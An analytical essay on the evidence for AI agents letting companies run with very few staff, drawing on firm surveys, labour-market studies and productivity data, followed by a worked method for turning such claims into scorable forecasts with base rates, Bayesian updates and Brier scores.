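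A doubling is large, but much smaller than a 45-fold increase in code. Researchers also have to decide which experiments to run and wait for computers to run them, and neither step gets 45 times faster when code is easier to produce. Google DeepMind reported no significant acceleration of its own progress in October, though one of its leaders, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said in an interview published in late November that AI helping to build its successors had been a major factor in recent gains.

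No AI laboratory has yet become small by using agents. In September 2025 Anthropic announced that it would triple its workforce outside the United States that year. Alphabet, Google DeepMind's parent, grew from about 181,000 employees to about 190,000 in the year to September 2025. Both figures predate Claude's rapid rise in 2026, so they are poor evidence about the newest agents. But Replit's engineering team roughly doubled in the first half of 2026, while its agents took over more of the coding.

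Job cuts caused by agents are hard to detect at growing AI laboratories. These companies have plenty of money, compete to be first and can always think of another experiment, so an engineer who gets twice as much done becomes more worth hiring. The effect should be easier to see in a department whose workload depends less on the company's ambition, such as the one that pays suppliers and closes the books each month. If a laboratory's revenue tripled and that department stayed the same size without buying more outside help, that would be better evidence that a company can run with a small team than any percentage of code written by AI.

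## What surveys of firms and national statistics show

Companies that make the news for cutting staff are a small and unusual sample. If lean-team companies were becoming common, surveys of ordinary firms should show it, and national figures for jobs and output should eventually show it too.

### How many firms use AI

The US Census Bureau sends its Business Trends and Outlook Survey to about 200,000 businesses every two weeks. In September 2023, 3.7% of them had used AI to produce goods or services in the previous two weeks, and by late 2025 about 10% had, according to *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026). In November 2025 the bureau began asking about AI use in "any of its business functions", and the figure jumped to 17.3%. The new wording explains that jump, but not the later rise to 24.6% in early October 2026, reported in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*.

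The bureau then changed the question again because of an executive order, and it now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI", as Willison (2026) reports in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*. The next two results were 24.2% and 25.0%, so the new term doesn't seem to have confused many people.

Large firms are more likely than small ones to use AI. Willison's averages for the autumn show that 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used it, compared with between 21% and 24% of those with fewer than 50. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports a rate of about 14% for retailers in May, so the furniture retailer would be ahead of most of its competitors just by using AI.

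In the European Union, 20% of businesses with ten or more employees used AI in 2025, up from 7.7% in 2021, according to figures from the EU statistics agency Eurostat in The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies*. National results for 2026 are much higher. In Germany, the share rose from 26% to 37% in a year, according to Destatis' *Mehr als jedes dritte Unternehmen nutzt 2026 künstliche Intelligenz* (2026). In Finland, it rose 17 percentage points to 55%, according to Statistics Finland's *Of enterprises 55 per cent used artificial intelligence technologies in 2026* (2026). Britain's national statistics office, the ONS, found that 35% of businesses used AI in June.

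Private surveys produce even higher figures. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares several of them, including one by the consultancy McKinsey and an index from the payments company Ramp. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia.

| Source | Who is counted | What counts as use | Share |
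|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, October 2026 | US firms with employees | Any business function, last two weeks | 24.6% |
| ONS, June 2026 | UK firms with 10 or more staff | At least one AI technology | 35% |
| Ramp, September 2026 | US businesses in Ramp's payments data | A payment for AI that month | 55.9% |
| Yotzov and colleagues | Firms of executives in four countries | Active use | 69% |
| McKinsey, May to June 2026 | Organizations of 1,719 respondents in 97 countries | Regular use in at least one function | Nearly 90% |

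These numbers are consistent with each other because they cover different firms and measure AI use differently. More than a third of McKinsey's respondents work for organizations with over $1 billion in revenue, while most American firms are tiny. Ramp misses free tools but counts subscriptions that nobody uses. A forecast that "most companies will use AI" could already be right or wrong, depending on which row is used to judge it.

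### From any use to finished work

Most official surveys count a firm as an AI user whether its agents settle every refund or a clerk asks a chatbot to polish an email. The UK government's *AI Adoption Research*, from early 2025, did ask about agents. It found that 16% of businesses used AI and that 7% of those used agents, or about one business in ninety overall. Agents have improved so much since then that the figure is useful mainly as a starting point.

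The best American evidence comes from extra questions that the Census Bureau added to its survey between November 2025 and February 2026. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) analyzes about 117,000 responses, from roughly a tenth of the businesses asked. Among firms using AI, 66% used it only to help people with their tasks. Of the firms that had replaced any tasks, 71% had replaced only a small number. So at most about 10% of AI users, or under 2% of all firms, had replaced more than a few tasks. The share that were lean-team companies could be no higher than that, and was surely far lower.

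Firms also tend to use AI less for the operational work that a lean-team company would need it to do. The most common uses were sales and marketing (52% of users), business strategy (45%) and IT (41%). The least common were buying supplies, production and distribution, which are a large part of that work. In Britain, only 10% of the AI users in the ONS survey, or about 3.5% of all firms with ten or more staff, described their use as extensive.

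### What firms report about jobs

The Census Bureau also asked how AI had affected "this business's total employment" over the previous six months. According to Tabarrok, 2.3% reported an increase, 2.0% a decrease and 95.7% no change. These seem to be percentages of the firms that use AI, because two years earlier 5.4% had reported a change, when only about 5% of all firms used AI. If so, about four in every thousand of all firms had cut jobs because of AI. The question records only the direction of the change, so a firm that cut one job counts the same as one that cut a thousand.

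Other surveys have found similar results. In a 2026 survey by the British Chambers of Commerce, 95% of small and mid-sized firms using AI reported no effect on workforce size over the past year, according to ISER's *Major jump in tech adoption*. The ONS found that staff cuts were more common among firms that use AI to improve their operations, but only 6% of these firms had cut staff, while 1% had added staff.

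Yotzov and colleagues asked executives how AI had affected their own firms over the past three years and what they expected over the next three. Nine in ten reported no effect so far on employment or productivity. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8%, and to cut employment by 0.7%, over the next three years. At the 40-person furniture retailer, a 0.7% cut would be about a quarter of one job. Employees expected employment to rise by 0.5%.

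Executives may be bad at imagining large changes. Those surveyed used AI for only 1.5 hours a week on average, so many had little experience of what it can do. They have, however, predicted adoption reasonably well. A US Bureau of Economic Analysis paper, reported by TechInformed, compared firms' plans with what they did six months later. In late 2025 just over 20% expected to use AI within six months, and just over 21% did. But it is much easier for a firm to predict whether it will buy a tool than how the tool will affect hiring.

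Bonney and colleagues find that firms were more likely to report job cuts if they used AI in more functions and invested more in changing how they operate. After accounting for both factors, employees' use of AI in their own tasks made no significant difference. This is a correlation, but it fits the idea that jobs disappear when a company reorganizes its work around AI, not simply when its staff use chatbots.

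### Young workers and the payroll data

Employers may not know how AI has affected their staffing, so economists also compare workers directly. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used monthly payroll records for millions of workers from ADP, the largest American payroll company. They sorted occupations by exposure to AI, meaning how much of the work a language model could help with or do. Since late 2022, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations had fallen 13% relative to the least exposed. The gap grew to 16% when they added data up to September 2025. Older workers in the same occupations had no such decline.

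AI's effect on jobs is hard to separate from everything else that happened to employers after 2022. To address this, Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare jobs within the same firm. Suppose a company cuts its young packers from 20 to 18 and its young customer service workers from 10 to 8. Weak sales could explain a 10% cut in both groups, so the researchers count only the extra fall in customer service, which is 11% relative to the packers.

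Something other than AI could still have hit the exposed jobs harder within each firm. The obvious candidate is the end of the software hiring boom when interest rates rose in 2022. The pattern remains without technology firms and computer occupations, which makes that explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out. The declines were also concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate work rather than to assist with it.

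In Denmark, by contrast, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) found that chatbots had no significant effect on earnings or hours in any of 11 exposed occupations, including software development, accounting and customer support. They could rule out average effects larger than 1%. Their paper, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, linked a survey of 25,000 workers to official records of pay and hours. They compared how pay and hours changed for chatbot users and non-users after ChatGPT appeared. Because keen users may differ from other workers in ways that affect their pay, they also compared workplaces that encouraged chatbots with workplaces that did not. Users saved about 3% of their working time, but little of that gain went into higher pay.

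The two studies disagree less than their titles suggest. If a company stops hiring graduates, its existing staff may keep the same pay and hours, so the damage would appear in the American study but barely in the Danish one. The Danish data also concern chatbots and end in 2024. *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Lichtinger and Hosseini, 2025) supports the hiring explanation, finding that American firms adopting AI reduced their junior staff relative to other firms, mostly through reduced hiring rather than dismissals.

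A 2026 update from Anthropic, *Labor market impacts of AI* by Massenkoff and McCrory, found no systematic rise in unemployment among highly exposed workers since late 2022. The rate at which young people started jobs in exposed occupations had fallen by about 14%, a result that was barely statistically significant. Anthropic has an interest in the subject, but it used the government's household survey, which others can check. Slower hiring of young people is so far the most credible sign of an effect on jobs, at least in the United States. That is a much smaller change than companies running with a handful of staff, and none of these studies covers the agents of late 2026.

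### Call centers

Call centers are where AI agents are most likely to be replacing people, because the work is mostly text and speech and companies can count the issues resolved. Revelio Labs (2026), a workforce data firm, reports in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* that employment was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak by October. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of chatbots. In the middle-income countries studied, half of the workers who left found other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay.

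A fall of 5.3% in under three years is about 2% a year, so ordinary turnover could account for it without any layoffs.

In the Philippines, a major center of the industry, the trade association counted about 60,000 extra workers in 2025, as The Straits Times (2026) reports in *AI was supposed to kill this industry. So why is it still growing?* The association has an interest in reporting growth, and its figure includes other outsourced office work as well as call centers. But both counts could be right, because companies in rich countries may be moving work to cheaper ones while AI reduces the total number of workers. Growth in the Philippines would then be weak evidence that AI can't do the job.

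### More code, a little more software

An early effect might also be expected in software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* At the top of that range, each release involves more than twice as much coding activity as before.

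Some of the extra code may improve products in ways that a count of releases doesn't measure. But the result also fits models in which the weakest step limits output. Users want only so much new software, so the last step, getting someone to download it, may be the hardest to speed up.

### Productivity and labor's share of income

If firms across the economy were producing the same output with far fewer people, output per hour would rise quickly. Output per hour in American nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November. That growth rate is at the low end of its range over the past two years, so there is no sign of an acceleration. But the 1.4% gain that executives forecast over three years would add only about half a percentage point a year, which would be easy to miss in figures that vary by more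 than that.

Labor's share of income has reached a record low, according to *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (International Business Times, 2026). Employee pay and benefits were 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter, and 2026 may be the first year since records began in 1929 in which they make up less than half.

Lean-team companies would push this share down, because most of their income goes to owners rather than staff. Suppose ordinary companies pay half of the income they generate to employees, and lean ones pay a tenth. If lean companies generated 1% of national income, labor's share would fall from 50% to 49.6%. But unusually high profits at chipmakers or rising rents would also lower it, and it had been drifting down for decades before AI agents existed. The record low is therefore consistent with the spread of lean companies but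 poor evidence of it.

### Why layoffs blamed on AI are a weak measure

Announced layoffs are quicker to count than national income, and they attract more attention. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counts announced job cuts by the reason employers give, and it attributed about 55,000 American cuts in 2025 to AI. By comparison, American employers lay off or discharge around 1.7 million people in a typical month, most of them without an announcement.

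The reasons employers give for job cuts are also unreliable. An employer with falling sales may attribute the cuts to AI because investors like to hear it, while another may avoid mentioning AI for fear of bad publicity or a dispute with its staff. Even an honest manager may not know whether AI was the cause. If the furniture retailer's sales fall by a tenth in the same month that an AI agent starts answering customers, and the retailer lets three people go, nobody can say which of those job losses were due to AI.

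Lean-team companies could spread widely while layoffs attributed to AI stayed near zero, because a company can be lean without laying anyone off. A startup that never hires a bookkeeper doesn't appear in any list of job cuts, and neither does an older company that leaves vacancies unfilled, as Klarna did.

### What would change first

Official statistics are slow to show change, partly because they take time to collect and revise, and partly because they describe averages. Suppose 10,000 companies of four people replaced 10,000 companies of 40. That would remove 360,000 jobs, or 15,000 a month if it took two years, while about five million Americans start new jobs every month. The new companies would be about one in 600 American employers, or less than 0.2%. The Census Bureau's figure for AI use has moved by more than a percentage point between one survey and the next, so a change that small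 would not stand out.

Some of the best data also leave out the companies most relevant to this question. The Census Bureau's survey covers only businesses with employees, so it omits zero-person companies and founders working alone with fifty agents. The bureau counts businesses without employees separately, from tax records, but publishes the results roughly two years late. Brynjolfsson and colleagues included only firms that were in the payroll data for the whole period from 2021, which excludes every startup founded since. An established firm's productivity can also fall at first when it reorganizes, because its staff may spend months writing procedures for agents before output rises.

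A shift to companies run by AI would probably appear first among young firms whose work is mostly digital, such as software firms, online shops and bookkeeping services. Their sales would grow much faster than their payrolls, without a matching rise in spending on contractors and outsourcing. Smaller startups alone would be weak evidence, because new American businesses were already starting with fewer employees before AI agents existed. Later, growing firms would advertise fewer jobs for bookkeepers, purchasing clerks and customer service staff. If agents were mainly assisting people, output per worker would instead rise in firms of all ages, and the mix of jobs would stay roughly the same.

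National productivity would be among the last figures to change. If lean companies needed a tenth of the usual labor and produced 1% of the country's output, productivity would be about 0.9% higher than without them. Spread over three years, that is 0.3 percentage points a year, which later revisions to the statistics could easily erase.

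## How to turn such a claim into a forecast that can be scored

The first lean-team companies would barely show up in national statistics, so a forecast about them has to specify its own evidence. A typical claim is that lean teams will run companies of agents within a few years. Nobody can score this because it doesn't define "a few years", "lean" or "run". A scorable version would be that by December 31, 2028, at least one company with $100 million in audited annual revenue will have no more than ten human workers, including contractors, and agents will do most of its operational work.

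The rewritten claim is on the second rung of the ladder of four claims and concerns the first case, not common use. Forecasters can choose other thresholds, such as $50 million or twenty workers, as long as they set them before anyone knows the result.

### Who decides, and from which records

| Part of the claim | Rule | Records |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million in annual revenue | Sales to outside customers in a 12-month financial year ending by the deadline, excluding royalties and investment income | Audited accounts |
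| No more than ten human workers | At most 20,000 paid hours that year (ten people at 2,000 hours), including outsourced work that similar firms do themselves | Payroll, contractors' invoices, suppliers' statements of hours |
| Agents do most of the operational work | In a random sample of 500 finished jobs, the ones no person touched make up over half of the hours that skilled people would have needed for the whole sample | Agents' logs, plus time estimates from two people in the same trade |

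A panel of three people chosen in advance, such as an auditor, a labor economist and an experienced writer of forecasting questions, could decide by majority vote. None of them should own shares in an AI company or have a bet on the result. Audits take months, so the panel would need until about September 2029. If no company had opened its records to the panel by then, the forecast would count as false.

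Most disputes would be about who counts as a worker. The rules for Manifold's *What will be the first one-person company* call independent contractors "the biggest loophole" and exclude companies that use them in place of employees. According to Gusto's *Not So Solo*, about a quarter of people who run a business alone spend more than 25% of their revenue on contractors. A company that spent 25% of $100 million in revenue this way could pay 250 contractors $100,000 each. The rule about royalties matters too, because a trust that owns oil rights can take in $100 million with no staff and no agents.

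No existing dataset could replace the panel. *The age of the solopreneur* (Tedeschi, Rama and Cruickshank, 2026) acknowledges that the payments company Stripe can't tell which of its new customers have employees. The paper also reports that until 2022 the US Census Bureau assumed that any business above a certain revenue had employees and reclassified those that reported none, so its data would have missed the companies this forecast is about.

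Missing data can leave a forecasting question without a valid answer. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026), an expert checked 100 questions written by AI agents and found three with no valid answer, all because the necessary data was unavailable. On Metaculus, where people write the questions, about 8% have historically had no valid answer. The rules therefore need a default answer in case no company comes forward.

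The rules also leave less time than the 2028 deadline suggests. A full year of sales has to start by January 1, 2028 to finish by the end of that December, and as of early December 2026, that start date is less than 13 months away.

### Starting from a base rate

About 30% of yes-or-no questions on Metaculus resolve yes, and Bosse and colleagues found a similar share, 29%, among their own 1,499 questions. People tend to ask whether something will change, and most things don't change by the deadline. Questions about whether a large institution would carry out an announced plan within three months almost always resolved no.

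That rate covers everything from hurricanes to court cases. A narrower one would use only predictions about AI. By August 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five prominent ones and counted one as correct. But five is a tiny sample, and the site deliberately picks the most publicized predictions, so, like any list of famous misses, it isn't representative.

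Companies that come close to qualifying are more informative. Medvi passed the revenue threshold in 2025 with two people on its payroll, but it would fail once its outsourced work was counted. Ben Broca, who sells AI tools to entrepreneurs, started his company in December 2025 and expects about $10 million in revenue in 2026 without having hired anyone, according to 新浪网. His agents write code, answer customers and issue refunds. To reach $100 million in 2028, his sales would have to more than triple in both 2027 and 2028.

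Such companies are extremely rare. Fortune (2026) reports that the United States has 29.8 million businesses without employees, with combined revenue of about $1.7 trillion, or an average of $57,000 each. Almost none of them will ever reach $100 million, but the forecast needs only one company in the world to do it. In Metaculus' *Will a company with 1 employee achieve a $1 billion valuation* (2025), 60 forecasters gave a 6% chance of such a valuation before 2030. That question allows only one employee rather than ten workers, but it also allows an extra year and requires only a high valuation from investors, not sales.

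A starting range of 5% to 30% seems reasonable. It is wide, but anyone who answers 80% would still need a good argument.

### Five conditions

The next step is to ask what would have to happen for the forecast to come true. The probabilities below are illustrative, not estimated from data. Each assumes all earlier conditions have been met. The last column gives the final answer when only that row's probability changes.

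| Condition | Probability | Product so far | Final answer if this input changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the start of 2028, agents can reliably do most of the operational work of some business this size | 75% | 75% | 9% at 50%; 15% at 90% |
| Enough customers and suppliers will deal with it | 90% | 68% | 11% at 80%; 14% at 95% |
| Law and insurance permit it | 95% | 64% | 12% at 90%; 13% at 99% |
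| A founder reaches $100 million and chooses to stay at ten workers | 40% | 26% | 5% at 15%; 22% at 70% |
| The company opens its records | 50% | 13% | 5% at 20%; 21% at 80% |

These inputs give a probability of 13%, and the two conditions that could change it most depend little on how good AI is. A founder with $100 million in sales can easily afford an eleventh worker, and hiring one to catch agents' mistakes would often pay for itself, so a founder who stays at ten must be stubborn or want to set a record. A private company also has little reason to show outsiders its logs, unless the founder wants publicity. Someone who follows only the progress of models might raise the first input from 75% to 90%, which adds less than three percentage points to the forecast.

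### The danger of multiplying low numbers

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination. He gave Trump at best a 50% chance at each, which comes to about 2% overall. *Multiple-Stage Fallacy* recounts that by late March 2016 Trump had passed four, and prediction markets gave him a 75% chance of the nomination, while Silver's figures for the last two stages would have implied 25%.

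The multiplication was correct, but the inputs were probably too low. *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (jefftk, 2016) quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that a forecaster has to judge each stage as if all the earlier ones had happened. A candidate who has survived four stages is stronger than he looked at the start. Similarly, if agents can run a $100 million business and customers accept them, thousands of founders will probably be trying it. The 40% in the fourth row has to assume those conditions. A forecaster who pictured today's founders might put 15% there, and the answer would drop to 5%.

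People are also reluctant to give very high probabilities, so adding stages lowers the final probability even when nothing else has changed. If a forecaster splits the first condition into five skills, such as remembering earlier orders and noticing mistakes, and gives each 85%, the product is 44%. Each skill would need about 94% to keep the original 75%. Some stages may also be unnecessary. For example, if a supplier refuses to deal with an agent, one of the ten people can phone.

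Splitting a question can still help. Bosse and colleagues had AI write three to five smaller questions for each of 500 forecasts, research them and give the results to Google's Gemini 3 Pro before it answered. Its average error fell from 0.141 to 0.132. The improvement could be partly luck, and the research on the smaller questions took place two days later, when a little more was known. The model used the smaller answers as background for its judgement and did not have to multiply them, which is a sensible way to treat the 13% too.

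Another check is to add possibilities instead of multiplying conditions. niplav's review of the evidence on these methods quotes a distinction between splitting a sales forecast into market size times market share and splitting it into regions. Here, kinds of company could take the place of regions. Suppose the chance that a qualifying company appears is 10% in software, 5% in online retail and 5% everywhere else. If these were independent, the chance of at least one would be 1 − (0.90 × 0.95 × 0.95), or 19%. This method tends to give too high a figure, because the three chances depend on the same models and would rise and fall together. A forecaster with 13% from one method and 19% from the other might settle on 15%.

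### A tenth of large firms

A much stronger claim is that a tenth of large firms will work this way by the same date. "Large firms" could mean the Fortune 500, so 50 companies would have to qualify. A limit of ten workers would be unreasonable for a company with billions in revenue, so a fairer rule is that each company must use at most a tenth of the human hours per dollar of revenue that it used in 2025, adjusting for inflation and counting outsourced work.

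Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 40% chance that agents become good enough for most kinds of large company by the start of 2028, a 5% chance that at least 50 boards then decide to rebuild around them, and a 10% chance that they finish within the year. Multiplying these gives 0.2%. Three low estimates in a row are a reason for suspicion, so an independent check is useful, and it also gives a low answer. Metaculus forecasters expect only about 16 more Fortune 500 companies to have fewer than 5,000 employees by 2030. That is a far easier test, and it allows two more years.

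The two claims differ mainly in how many companies have to succeed. If 1,000 startups try to become the first lean-team company of this size, each needs about a 1 in 6,000 chance for the chance that at least one succeeds to be 15%. For a tenth of large firms to qualify, the average large firm needs about a 10% chance.

Results can also improve for the top startups while getting worse for the typical one. Carey (2026), in *Solo founding is at an all-time high*, looked at startups that a single founder had incorporated through Stripe. In 2025, revenue in the first six months was 19% higher than a year earlier for the top tenth but 23% lower for the median startup.

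### Updating on new evidence

A forecaster can revise the 15% when new evidence arrives by using the method in *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026), which is to convert the probability to odds and multiply the odds by a likelihood ratio. This ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the forecast will come true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the forecast will not.

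Suppose that in mid-2027 a company with eight workers, contractors included, publishes audited revenue of $40 million. A forecaster thinks there was a 60% chance of seeing such a company by then if the forecast is going to come true, and a 20% chance if it is not. The likelihood ratio is 3. The calculation is:

- Starting odds: 0.15/0.85 = 0.176
- New odds: 0.176 × 3 = 0.529
- New probability: 0.529/1.529 = 35%

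If a second newspaper then profiles the same company, the forecaster should not multiply by 3 again, because that would raise the probability to 61% based on only one set of accounts. Most news warrants a ratio much closer to 1. A record score on an office-work test might have a ratio of 1.1, which would move 15% to 16%. If no company has come close by January 2028, the probability should fall, even if nothing has gone wrong.

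Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020), in *Small steps to accuracy*, studied more than 400,000 forecasts on almost 500 geopolitical questions from a tournament that ran from 2011 to 2015. The most accurate forecasters made frequent, small updates. The less skilled tended to re-enter their old answers or make rare, large changes. Small updates may partly reflect skill rather than cause accuracy, since the people who made them had better first forecasts and so less to correct. But the habit seems teachable. About half of the participants, chosen at random, received an hour of training, and Scientific American reports that they then updated more often, in smaller steps, and more accurately than the rest.

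### The Brier score

The usual measure of a forecast's accuracy is the Brier score, (*q* − *o*)², where *q* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 0. A forecaster who gives the rewritten claim 15% scores 0.02 if no company qualifies and 0.72 if one does. Some researchers, including Atanasov and colleagues, use a version that is twice as large, so readers need to check the scale before comparing scores.

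Forecasters get the best expected score by giving their honest probability. If the true probability is *p* and the forecast is *q*, the expected score is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)², which is lowest when *q* equals *p*. For example, if the true probability is 15%, an honest forecast of 15% has an expected score of 0.128. Exaggerating to 30% or dismissing the idea at 0% raises the expected score to 0.15.

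Always answering 50% guarantees a score of 0.25. *Foresight Arena* (2026) reports that superforecasters scored 0.096 and the general public 0.121 in 2024 on ForecastBench, a standard test of forecasters. Scores are only comparable on the same questions, because some sets are easier than others. On Bosse and colleagues' questions, someone who answered 29% every time would have scored 0.21, while the best AI model scored 0.134.

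A single result is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill. An executive who gives the rewritten claim 90% will score 0.01 if it comes true, but so will someone who picked 90% by luck. Bosse and colleagues point out that it takes many questions to tell a well-calibrated forecaster who says 70% from a poorly calibrated one who says 60%. It is better to score the same person on a batch of questions that resolve sooner, such as whether any company with ten workers will report $30 million in revenue for 2027.

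### Whom to ask

Studies of forecasting give some guidance on whose probabilities to use. *Programming Prescience* (2026) lists habits that distinguish accurate forecasters, such as looking for evidence against their own view, and notes that combining several forecasts also improves accuracy. According to *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a crowd's combined forecast is often more accurate than experts' forecasts, which are often poor even in their own field.

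AI is now a cheap alternative to human forecasters. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, that the best models had probably matched superforecasters. Good Judgment objected in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts in that comparison dated from 2024. Better evidence comes from a live contest described in Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, where ten professional forecasters finished ahead of a team of the ten best bots, but by so little that it could easily have been luck.

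Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that about a year earlier AI forecasters did significantly worse on conditional questions, which make up most of the table of five conditions. He also notes that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026 they gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem that year, and it solved one in November. This pattern of underestimation is a reason to raise the first input in the table, but not necessarily the fourth or fifth, which depend on founders.

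### Questions for any new claim

| Question | An answer nobody can score | An answer somebody can score |
|---|---|---|
| Which rung of the ladder is it on? | "AI will run companies" | Agents do most operational work under a lean team |
| What is the deadline, and for what? | "Within a few years" | The first such company, in a financial year ending by December 31, 2028 |
| What counts? | "A handful of people" | At most 20,000 paid hours, outsourced work included |
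| Who gains if people believe it? | "Everyone" | The speaker sells agents, and has or hasn't bet on the result |
| What would change the speaker's mind? | "It's inevitable" | No company with ten workers passes $30 million in 2027 |

If the speaker has something to sell, a reader can ask for a probability and keep a record of it. The hardest question to answer is often which earlier events would change that probability. The Forecasting Research Institute has tried to find such events with a method called conditional trees, in which experts on AI risk propose earlier events that would shift their forecasts of a distant one.

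Some forecasters change their minds in public. In 2025 Robert de Neufville wrote that the best language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026), he wrote that the models had come close, and cited the contests that had persuaded him.
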